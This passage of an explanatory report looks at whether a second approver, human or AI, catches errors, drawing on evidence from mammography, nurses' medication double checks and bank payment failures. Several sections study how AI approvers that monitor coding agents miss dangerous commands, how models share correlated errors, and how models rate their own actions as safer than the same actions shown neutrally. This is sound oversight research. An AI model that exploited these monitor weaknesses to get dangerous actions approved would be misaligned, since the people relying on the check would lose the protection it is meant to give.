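The remaining radiologist still made a difference. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, which would be about 245. The AI and one radiologist together therefore found about 16 more than the AI alone, an increase of 6% or 7%. In Anthropic's study, adding the human increased the AI's total by less than 1%. The radiologists were specialists whose task was to examine the whole image, whereas the testers had a line of text that interrupted the task they were trying to finish.

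MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, used AI to decide when a second radiologist was needed. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or a process in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists in this group could also see the AI's advice. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

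Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, about as much as expected given that roughly 90% of the images needed only one reader. For every 1,000 women, they made about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

Finding more cancers isn't always better, since some would never have caused harm. A more telling measure is how many women are diagnosed with cancer after a normal result and before their next screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse on this measure, and it did. The trial also reported false positives, which Anthropic's post did not. In an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

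Routine screening has produced similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark's national program rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons weren't randomized, so other changes could explain some of the improvement.

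Replacing one of two radiologists with an AI saves less than half of the human work, because an AI and a radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the substitution on 275,900 past cases. The share that needed arbitration, in which someone settles a disagreement, rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, and the human workload fell by 30% to 45%. A company that replaced its second approver with an AI should expect a similar result, with many fewer routine reviews but more disputes for experienced people to settle.

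England is about to test the substitution on a much larger scale. A £10 million program announced in November 2026 is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the human second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

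Screening is an unusually favorable case for AI approval. The AI examines the original image, and later tests show whether a suspicious patch was cancer, so its errors are easy to count. Nobody alters a mammogram to hide a tumor, whereas a person who submits a fraudulent invoice is trying to deceive both approvers.

### Whether two models make the same mistakes

In ScreenTrustCAD, a person and a machine checked the same image, but in Claude Code one model proposes the command and another approves it. The two models may have learned from much the same text, so whatever led the agent into a mistake could also lead the checker to accept it. The testers' study can't show whether this happens, because the testers planted the dangerous commands instead of using mistakes that Claude had made. The 52 real cases are more relevant, and the earlier version of auto mode missed about one in six of them.

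Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made an early large-scale measurement of how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

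Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two such models are each wrong in 8% of cases, one is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the other is. Choosing a different supplier made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

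People also make the same mistakes as each other, so the fair comparison is between a second model and a second person. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Across three sets of questions, the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. The figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On this evidence, a second model is a less independent check on a model than a second person is on a person.

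Some of these papers count votes, but a two-person rule works differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but if every approval is required, that model can stop the act. However, a lone dissenter is often wrong, so someone has to sort the good objections from the bad.

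For approvals, the important number is therefore how often all the checkers are wrong together. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

The obvious remedy is to have a different model check the work. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using a task close to an approver's. A Claude model wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by that Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

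Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between leading models and small models that anyone can download. The correlation between their errors was only 0.07. But the small models chose the better of two answers only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance, so as approvers they would refuse many good requests. Song likewise found no advantage in having a lightweight model from another company do the review.

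*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action they have just taken as safer than the same action presented neutrally. An AI approver should therefore at least run separately from the agent it reviews, as Anthropic's does.

A different kind of check is probably more independent than a second AI. Software that compares an account number with the supplier's file shares no training data with any model, and neither does an employee who phones the supplier. If an AI's approval counts, the other approval should come from someone or something that can be right when the AI is wrong, and a second AI is a weak candidate for that.

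### Who answers for an AI's approval

A common objection to AI approval is that nobody can hold an AI to account. An employee who approves a fraudulent payment may have to explain the decision, and could lose their job or face prosecution. Knowing this may make the employee check more carefully. A model has no job to lose, and its explanation of an approval may not describe what produced the approval.

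Supporters can reply that, in the experiments described earlier, attempts to make people accountable did little to improve their checking, while feedback on individual work helped. A company can measure an AI's work more thoroughly than any employee's. It can run a thousand planted commands through the model overnight, find out which kinds it misses, and repeat the test after every change. An employee would notice such a test and perform worse by the end of it.

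That answers the part of the objection about learning from mistakes, but it leaves open who is responsible when a customer's data is lost. Kunsman says the user is: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Amazon took a similar position when it blamed its December outage on user error. This position works when one person uses an agent for their own tasks, but it undermines the claim that the AI is a second approver, because the engineer who requests an act would also be responsible for the AI's approval of it.

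Someone other than the engineer would have to be accountable for the AI's approval. A company could name an owner in another department who sets the AI's rules, reviews its errors and cannot make the requests it approves. The engineer would have no authority over the owner or the AI. Two people would again be accountable, but the engineer would answer for a particular deletion, while the owner, who never saw it, could answer only for how often the AI goes wrong.

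For a small refund, a checker with a low error rate seems good enough. Banks and shops already accept some losses, and a manager who keeps them low is doing the job well. A low error rate is much less satisfactory for an act that could ruin a company or injure someone, because the people affected will want to know why somebody thought this particular act was right, and a 1% error rate is not an answer to that question.

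The worst arrangement would be to let the AI decide and keep a human approver only to take the blame. The tired testers in Anthropic's study stopped only about one in 20 dangerous commands. An approver like that can sign for a decision and be held accountable for it, but does little to check it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* makes the related point that human overseers need the training to notice a problem and the authority to act on it.

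### The European rule that requires two people

In at least one area, European law does not let an AI count as the second approver. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organization that uses certain biometric systems may not act on an identification unless at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it. The official text, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, also requires these people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. "Natural persons" means human beings, so neither the system that found the match nor another AI can be one of the two.

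The rule covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that compares a face from security camera footage with a database of pictures from the internet. A system that checks faces at a stadium entrance against a list of banned fans falls outside the definition because people have to step in front of the camera to get in. The stadium could therefore turn a fan away by mistake without two people having confirmed the match, unless another rule requires that check.

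The requirement for a second person does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This large exception includes some of the uses in which a false match can do the most harm, since it could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

The rule also does not apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most obligations for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes biometrics.

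There are reasons for both confirmations to come from people, although some of the evidence above would have supported lawmakers if they had let an AI provide one. The AI is already the maker here, since it proposes the match, and a second model trained on similar photographs might confuse the same two faces. Two people can also be held responsible for an arrest in a way that a model can't.

The word "separately" in the article suggests that neither person should rely on the other's conclusion, but both may start from the match the AI proposed, which would prime them to agree with it. An organization could go beyond the law by showing each person several similar faces without marking the one the system chose. If both picked the same face, that would be stronger evidence than if both had simply confirmed the system's match.

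## Does a second check catch errors? Evidence from medication

The European rule on biometric matches is based on the assumption that a second person's confirmation is useful, and the four answers about the role of AI also depend on how useful it is. The more of the first person's errors a second check catches, the stronger the case for enforcing it and the better any replacement has to be. Hospitals can measure this better than most organizations, because nurses give drugs many times a day and researchers can compare what each patient received with what the doctor ordered.

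### Double checks at a children's hospital in Sydney

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the notes with the patient's chart to find errors.

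The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Its policy set out the steps and prohibited nurses from sharing details of the drug before or during the check. The nurses checked independently for 36 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), the check was primed, meaning that the nurses shared information during at least one step, so some of these checks may have been mostly independent. For the other 231 (6.5%), the nurses left the second check incomplete or skipped it. An auditor who looked only for a second signature would probably have thought compliance was excellent.

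When hospital policy required a double check, doing one made no measurable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The errors were not significantly less serious either. Few doses lacked a complete double check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

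Double-checking had better results when nurses could choose whether to do it. A second check was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses double-checked 416 of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Only seven of these checks were independent, so a primed check isn't necessarily useless. When a nurse who is unsure about a dose asks a colleague to look at it, the colleague knows the doubt is real. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask.

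The result may also reflect how busy the nurses were. Those who double-checked by choice were less likely to be doing two things at once, and someone with time to find a colleague probably has time to read the label carefully. Because the nurses chose which doses to double-check, the study can't fully separate the effect of good judgment from the effect of being less busy.

Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Checks took 7.9 minutes for drugs given into a vein and 5.5 minutes for others. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time spent looking for a second nurse. An earlier study on a geriatric ward had estimated only 17 hours per 1,000 doses. Part of the difference may be that drugs for children take more calculation and preparation.

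Sydney's nurses don't seem unusual in skipping parts of the check. In the simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff had to spot or avoid eight planted hazards. They dealt with a median of six but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other items.

### Trials with planted errors

Nurses rarely check independently on the wards, so researchers have to use simulations to study what an independent check can achieve. They plant errors and count how many the nurses find.

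Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks. In the double-check group, 7 of the 21 pairs (33%) identified errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs (9%) in the single-check group. The difference is large but rests on only nine successful pairs, and most pairs in both groups failed to identify errors. According to NursingCenter (2019), double checks were more effective at catching a wrong vial, but their advantage with doses miscalculated for the patient's weight was not statistically significant.

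Four of the trial's single-check pairs double-checked anyway, so the measured benefit of double-checking may be smaller than the real one. In some double-check pairs, the first nurse was worried about the dose, but the second offered false reassurance or hurried the first nurse along.

A larger randomized trial, published in March 2026, tested independent double checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Two nurses took part in each of 41 two-hour simulations, sometimes checking alone and sometimes double-checking independently. The researchers randomized the order of these two conditions and the sets of drugs. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

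Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%, but only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited. The last column of the table shows the calculated percentage that double checks would have caught if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | If misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
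| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The less experienced nurses appear to have done worse with a partner than alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. They also caught more errors alone than the experienced nurses did, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this may be chance.

Double-checking added about five minutes for each set of drugs. The researchers concluded that independent double checks may be unsuitable as a universal policy, and that hospitals might gain more by improving single checks.

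Unlike an ordinary shift, the simulation gave nurses more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses, and nurses who keep finding errors have reason to keep looking. On a ward, where most checks find nothing, both kinds of check may catch a smaller share of errors. The trial also made nurses check independently, which nurses in Sydney almost never did unprompted.

### What the systematic reviews conclude

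Reviewers have had too few good studies to settle whether a second check catches medication errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, which covers research up to October 2010, included 16 articles, but only one reported a randomized trial in a clinical setting. In that trial, double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that the trial's researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

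The reduction is about one error per 1,160 medications. If double-checking takes 17 hours of nurses' time per 1,000 doses, as on the geriatric ward, preventing one error takes about 20 hours. At Sydney's rate of 107 hours per 1,000 doses, it takes about 124 hours. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different hospitals. Twenty hours would be well spent preventing a fatal overdose, but not a trivial slip.

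A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, none of which investigated whether double-checking changed how often patients were harmed. The reviewers rated three studies as good. One showed a significant reduction in errors, one showed no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that double checks prevent more errors than single checks.

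Supporters of double-checking objected. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* counts both of the good studies that measured effectiveness as positive. The disagreement may be about how to count Douglass and colleagues' trial, in which the double check was significantly better at catching the wrong vial but not significantly better at catching the wrong dose.

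The two sides are closer than they seem, because ISMP, the medication safety institute, recommends independent double checks only for selected uses. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists some of the favorable evidence. One study put the detection rate of an independent double check at 95%, regardless of workload or time on shift. A study of drug errors in anesthesia put the rate for a second person's check at 58%. These rates don't show how much the second person added, since a careful nurse working alone might have caught many of the same errors.

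In another study listed by ECRI, a simulation, second nurses used checklists to look for drugs that were about to go to the wrong patient. They caught 15% of these errors using a checklist without an instruction to verify the patient's identity, and 80% using one with that instruction. A checklist seems to have helped little unless it directed the nurses to the item that was wrong.

A few organizations have dropped the requirement. A cancer center in Singapore did so after its double checks became a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to make them independent failed. The center had six to eight reported errors a year before the change and four a year afterward. Staff don't report every error, though, so this shows only that nothing went obviously wrong.

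More training alone may not make nurses check independently. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that the obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Some nurses also skip checks they consider unnecessary.

### How much the second look adds

The trial of 82 nurses makes it possible to estimate how much the second look contributed. Let *m* be the share of errors that the first nurse misses, and *c* the share of those missed errors that the second nurse also misses. The share that the pair catches is

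1 − *mc*.

A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of errors. If the second nurse's misses had been unrelated to the first's, *c* would also be 33.7%, and the pair would have caught 1 − 0.337², or 88.6%, of errors. They caught 77.7% and missed 22.3%. If the first nurse in a pair checked as carefully as a nurse alone, the second missed 22.3 ÷ 33.7, or about 66%, of the errors the first missed, nearly twice the miss rate of a nurse alone.

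This can happen even if the two nurses don't influence each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and nobody misses them, while each nurse independently misses 67.4% of the other half. One nurse alone misses 33.7% of all errors. The errors left for the second nurse are all hard, so the second nurse misses 67.4% of them, and the pair catches 77.3% of all errors, almost exactly the result of the trial.

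To reduce this kind of dependence, the second person has to use a method that makes different errors easy to find. For example, if one nurse calculates the dose from the child's weight, the other could look up the usual range for a child of that age.

### The nuclear industry's formula for dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants need to know how often a checker will miss a colleague's mistake, but they seldom have data. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980, NUREG/CR-1278) offered a way to estimate this rate. The handbook describes complete independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual".

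Swain and Guttmann divide dependence into five levels. Let *N* be the chance that the checker would miss an error without dependence. Each level moves that chance some distance toward 100%, and high dependence moves it halfway, to (1 + *N*)/2. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the handbook's final edition, published in 1983. The table shows the results for the nurses, with *N* at 33.7%.

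| Dependence | Formula | Second nurse misses | Pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

The observed 77.7% is almost the same as the formula's result for high dependence. High dependence also fits the handbook's advice to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place and when the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two nurses who check the same dose one after the other meet most of those conditions.

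However, the close match is partly luck. Across the 95% confidence interval for the double-check detection rate, the second nurse would have missed between 54% and 80% of the errors the first missed. After adjustment for other factors, the trial's estimate of the benefit of double-checking is 11%, less than the 17% that the two detection rates imply. An 11% improvement on the single-check rate of 66.3% is 73.6%, which would mean the second nurse missed about 78% of the errors the first missed.

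Swain and Guttmann did not measure the 50% in their formula either. They chose values that gave believable answers and called them interim. Yang and Park say the values had no documented technical basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. In *P-203*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, Boring and Gertman (2016) teach the same formula as part of a later method. The regulator has since developed a model that draws on behavioral and cognitive science (Kichline, Xing and Chang, *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*).

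Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from an experiment in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. Across eight pairs of actions, they estimated that failing at the first raised the chance of failing at the second by 20% to 100% of the gap between its usual level and certainty. But each estimate came from only 12 to 16 attempts, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. The experiment also tested successive actions by the same person, so it can't show how much two checkers depend on each other.

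The formula changes the estimated miss rate most when the checker is very good. Under high dependence, a checker who would miss one error in 100 when working alone misses about half of a colleague's errors. If the first person also misses one in 100, an error gets past both about once in 200 times instead of once in 10,000. The nurses' results can't confirm this because nurses working alone missed a third of the errors, but the results are a reason to distrust any safety claim based on multiplying two small miss rates.

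### Social loafing makes the first look worse

The estimate that the second nurse missed 66% assumes that the first nurse in a pair looked as carefully as a nurse working alone. The trial of 82 nurses suggests otherwise. Nurses with less than five years' experience were 26% better at detecting errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They were evidently less careful because they expected the second nurse to catch errors.

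Nurses checking alone missed 27% of the errors, and pairs missed 33%. The simple calculation is misleading here, because dividing 33% by 27% implies that the second nurse missed 122% of the errors that got past the first, which is impossible. If the first nurse in a pair instead caught about 58% of the errors (73.0% divided by 1.26), that nurse missed 42%, and the second missed about 78% of those.

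For all the nurses together, the second nurse's 66% miss rate combines the effects of a weaker first check and a second check that missed many of the same errors. Suppose, for illustration, that having a partner reduced the first nurse's detection rate from 66.3% to 60%. The second nurse would then have missed about 56% of the remaining errors, not 66%. Social loafing by the first nurse could explain the entire shortfall only if the first nurse's detection rate fell to about 34%, half of what a nurse achieved alone. That seems unlikely, so the second nurse probably did miss many of the same errors.

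The experienced nurses came much closer to the ideal. On the simple calculation, their second look missed about 48% of what the first had missed, compared with 37% for an experienced nurse alone. The 48% is near the handbook's level of moderate dependence.

This distinction matters for improving the check, though not for measuring how many errors reach patients, because the two problems have different remedies. If the first nurse has relaxed, feedback on individual performance may help, as it did for people who monitored automation in pairs. If both nurses miss the same errors, they need different information or different methods.

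### When two nurses read the same AI summary

Swain and Guttmann also give an example of dependence from shared information. A customer gives a tax preparation firm an incorrect but believable record of expenses. The firm can't detect the false expenses because it depends completely on what the customer provides, though its arithmetic can still be independent of the customer's.

An AI summary of a patient's chart could have the same effect. Suppose two nurses check doses against the summary and never open the chart, and consider 1,000 doses that each contain an error. All the rates for the AI and the nurses who use it are invented. In 5% of cases the summary hides the error, and everyone who relies on it misses it. In the rest, the summary makes the error easier to see, so each nurse misses only 10%, and their misses are unrelated. If *q* is the share of errors that the summary hides and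 *m* is the share that a nurse misses when it doesn't, two nurses miss

*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*².

The last row of the table assumes that the second nurse works only from the chart and misses the same share of errors whether or not the summary hides them. That share is 33.7%, the rate at which nurses alone missed errors in the trial.

| Who checks | Errors missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One nurse with the summary | 145 |
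| Two nurses with the same summary | 60 |
| Three nurses with the same summary | 51 |
| One nurse with the summary, one with the chart | 49 |

Two nurses without AI missed the equivalent of 223 errors per 1,000 in the trial, so the AI summary helps a great deal in this example. But the summary causes 50 of the 60 errors that still get past two nurses, and adding more readers of the summary cannot bring the total below 50.

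The nurse with the chart misses more than twice as many errors as one with the summary, yet makes a better partner. This advantage holds only if that nurse can catch the errors the AI hides. If the doctor's handwritten 3 looks like an 8, the AI and the nurse may both read it as an 8. With these invented rates, sharing the summary is better if the nurse with the chart misses more than 55% of the errors the AI hides. That could easily happen, since second nurses in the trial missed about 66% of the errors that got past the first. A hospital could test this by planting errors that the AI is known to miss and measuring how often nurses with the chart catch them.

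### An AI that reminds, enforces or replaces the second nurse

None of these experiments with nurses tested an AI in any of these roles, so the implications for AI are inferences.

An AI that only reminded nurses to get a second check would have helped little in Sydney, where nurses already did a full double check, though nearly always a primed one, for 93.5% of the doses that required it. A reminder about a particular item is more promising, given how much the prompt to verify the patient's identity helped. For example, the AI could ask the second nurse to read the dose from the chart before looking at the syringe. The reminder should not mention the dose, because that would prime the check.

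An AI or ordinary software that enforces the rule could do more than collect two signatures. It could require the second nurse to enter the drug and dose from the original order before seeing the first nurse's entry, and block the drug's release if the two entries differ. This would make it harder for the first nurse's entry to prime the second nurse, but the nurses could still talk to each other.

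Enforcing double checks could also lead to fewer of them if the system is slow. Nurses in Sydney had 28% lower odds of doing a required double check when they used electronic medication charts instead of paper. The researchers suggest this was because both nurses had to log in to sign. The evidence favors enforcing fewer checks, making those independent, and letting nurses ask for others when they are unsure, because checking every dose would take time nurses need to do the checks well.

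If the second nurse misses about 66% of the errors the first nurse missed, an AI replacing the second nurse needs to catch only a little more than a third of those errors to do better. If the AI caught half, the first nurse and the AI together would catch about 83% of all errors, compared with 77.7% for two nurses, and the second nurse would be free for other work.

But this also assumes that the first nurse stays as careful as a nurse working alone. With an AI that catches half of what the nurse misses, the gain disappears if the nurse's detection rate falls from 66.3% to about 55%. If it fell as much as it did among less experienced nurses in pairs, it would be about 53%. People relax when they think a robot has already checked a circuit board, so nurses might relax when they know an AI will check the dose. A hospital that wants to test this should measure what the nurse catches before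 and after it introduces the AI, as well as what the two catch together.

The AI can check only what it can observe. Bar-code scanners already compare the drug and the wristband with the record. Ordinary software can also compare a dose with the patient's recorded weight. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, double checks showed no significant advantage in catching doses that were wrong for the patient's weight. Neither the scanners nor the software can detect whether a clear liquid in a syringe is the drug on the label, or whether the nurse is about to inject a drug that the patient should swallow. In the opioid simulation, 7% of participants gave the drug by the wrong route.

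These studies measured only mistakes, but a second nurse who watches a colleague draw up an opioid may also deter theft. A hospital that removed that nurse because an AI caught more dosing errors could lose that deterrent.

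## Does a second approver stop fraud and wrong payments? Evidence from banking

Banks use a second approver to stop theft, which the hospital studies didn't measure, as well as mistakes. But the evidence from banking is thinner. No bank seems to have compared one approver with two in a randomized trial, and the public rarely hears about the frauds that a checker stops. Even near misses, in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money, mostly stay private. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, note that American banks don't have to report them to regulators. The remaining evidence is a few well-documented failures, which show how maker-checker breaks down but not how often it works. An AI that prepares or approves payments could fail in the same ways.

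### How maker-checker works in a payment system

Suppose a Dutch manufacturer owes a steel supplier €48,200. A clerk, the maker, enters the supplier's name, account number, the amount and the payment date. The payment system saves this as a pending entry, which the clerk can correct but can't release. A checker compares the entry with the invoice and either releases the money or sends the entry back. In stricter systems, the checker can't see the maker's figures at first and has to type the amount and account number from the invoice, which brings maker-checker close to an independent double check.

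The amount usually determines who must approve a payment. The manufacturer might require one checker for payments up to €100,000, two above that, and the finance director above €1 million. A clerk who wants to avoid the second checker could split a €150,000 payment into two of €75,000, so the limit also has to apply to the total for each supplier over a day or a week.

The maker and the checker log in with separate credentials, and the system prevents the user account that entered a payment from releasing it. The system also has to control who can edit the list of suppliers. If a clerk can replace the steel company's bank account number with a friend's, a payment to the friend will match the list when the checker compares them.

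In reconciliation, someone who neither entered nor released the payment compares the company's books with the bank's statement after the money has gone. This is too late to prevent a wrong payment, but the check uses a different record, so it can catch an error that everyone missed on the payment screen.

Supervisors expect banks to separate these duties but let the banks decide most of the details. The Basel Committee, in which the world's main banking supervisors set common standards, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* in 1998. The framework lists approvals, verification and reconciliation among a bank's basic controls and says banks should not give one person conflicting responsibilities. It doesn't set an amount above which two people must agree, and a bank can satisfy the principle with a checker who sees only what the maker sees, as happened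 twice at Citi.

### Citi's Revlon payment and its $81 trillion credit

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them nearly $900 million, because it also repaid the principal, which wasn't due for another three years. According to the trial judge's 2021 opinion, three people had approved the payment, two contractors in India and a Citibank manager in Delaware.

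The bank's software made the task confusing. The easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. Staff had to fill in three fields to divert it, but all three people believed that one was enough. The email requesting the manager's final approval described the principal as going to the internal account, so the manager was primed to expect that. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. Because everyone expected the interest to leave, the warning didn't alert them to the mistake.

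The third approver added little because all three people saw the same screen and had the same wrong idea of how it worked. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. None of them had independent information, such as the total about to leave the bank, which was more than 100 times what they intended to send.

Citi noticed the next day, after the money had reached the lenders. Some returned it, but others kept about $500 million. The trial judge let them, partly because each payment matched to the penny what Revlon owed, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022. An AI that looks for odd amounts would have trouble catching such an error, since a payment that equals an outstanding debt looks normal. To catch it, the AI would need information about what Citi intended to pay that day.

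Citi's other mistake was much larger but did far less damage. In April 2024 it credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin explain that a sanctions filter had stopped four payments to a customer's escrow account in Brazil, and that the payments remained stuck after Citi cleared them. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official checked the entry and also missed the error.

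A third employee found the erroneous entry 90 minutes after it posted, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances, and Citi reversed it several hours later. Fortune (2025) cites experts who call mistakes of this size extremely rare. Citi said that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts and that its controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank.

The amount was more than 30 times Citi's total assets. Probably neither of the first two employees read it, since both are unlikely to have thought it reasonable. A simple limit on the back-up screen would have caught the error they missed. The third employee caught it by checking a different record, and had time to act only because the money was still inside the bank. In the Revlon case, reconciliation a day later revealed the error but could not reverse the payment.

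Citi had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin describe. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses this large were unusual at American banks. The count covers only payments that Citi processed, not errors that a checker sent back, so it shows that checkers miss some enormous mistakes but not what share they catch.

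### Bangladesh Bank and stolen credentials

In February 2016, intruders who had taken over computers at Bangladesh's central bank used them to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out dollars that Bangladesh kept there. They tried to steal almost $1 billion and got away with about $81 million. The theft did not result from anyone at the central bank misreading something.

A criminal complaint from the US Department of Justice describes how investigators believe the intruders got into the bank's systems. In January and February 2015, they posed as a job applicant and emailed bank employees a link to a résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the intruders had a hidden way into the network, and in May someone opened accounts in the Philippines in the names of people who didn't exist. The intruders waited until late January 2016 to move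 to the system that connected the bank to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. From there they could impersonate employees authorized to create and send messages.

The attackers in such cases had all obtained credentials with authority to "create, approve and submit" messages, according to a SWIFT statement quoted in Business Insider's *Cyber criminals have found a way to break into the fabric*. An intruder with those credentials can act as both maker and checker, and software that counts approvals would not detect this because each approval comes from a valid account.

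The New York Fed accepted the messages for the same reason. Fortune (2016) reports that Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, said staff had "acted properly" in releasing the money because the hackers had valid credentials. That seems fair, because staff could confirm that an order came from Bangladesh Bank's system but not that anyone at the bank wanted the payment. The bank in Sri Lanka that was due to receive another $20 million stopped that transfer. That bank was outside the network that the intruders controlled.

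The intruders also interfered with reconciliation. Banks normally keep a printed or electronic confirmation of each SWIFT message and a database record. According to the complaint, malware interfered with both and then deleted evidence of this. Citi's third employee could find the $81 trillion error because the account balances were accurate, but staff won't find a theft by checking their books against a record that the thief has altered to hide it.

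Separate credentials give much less protection if the same intruder can reach both. Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into any one device. If the maker and checker approve on unconnected devices, the chance of breaking into both is about 1 in 10,000. If both log in from computers on one network, and control of the network is enough to capture both logins, the chance is close to 1 in 100. An AI agent that can reach the checker's login creates the same weakness.

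### Arup and the faked video call

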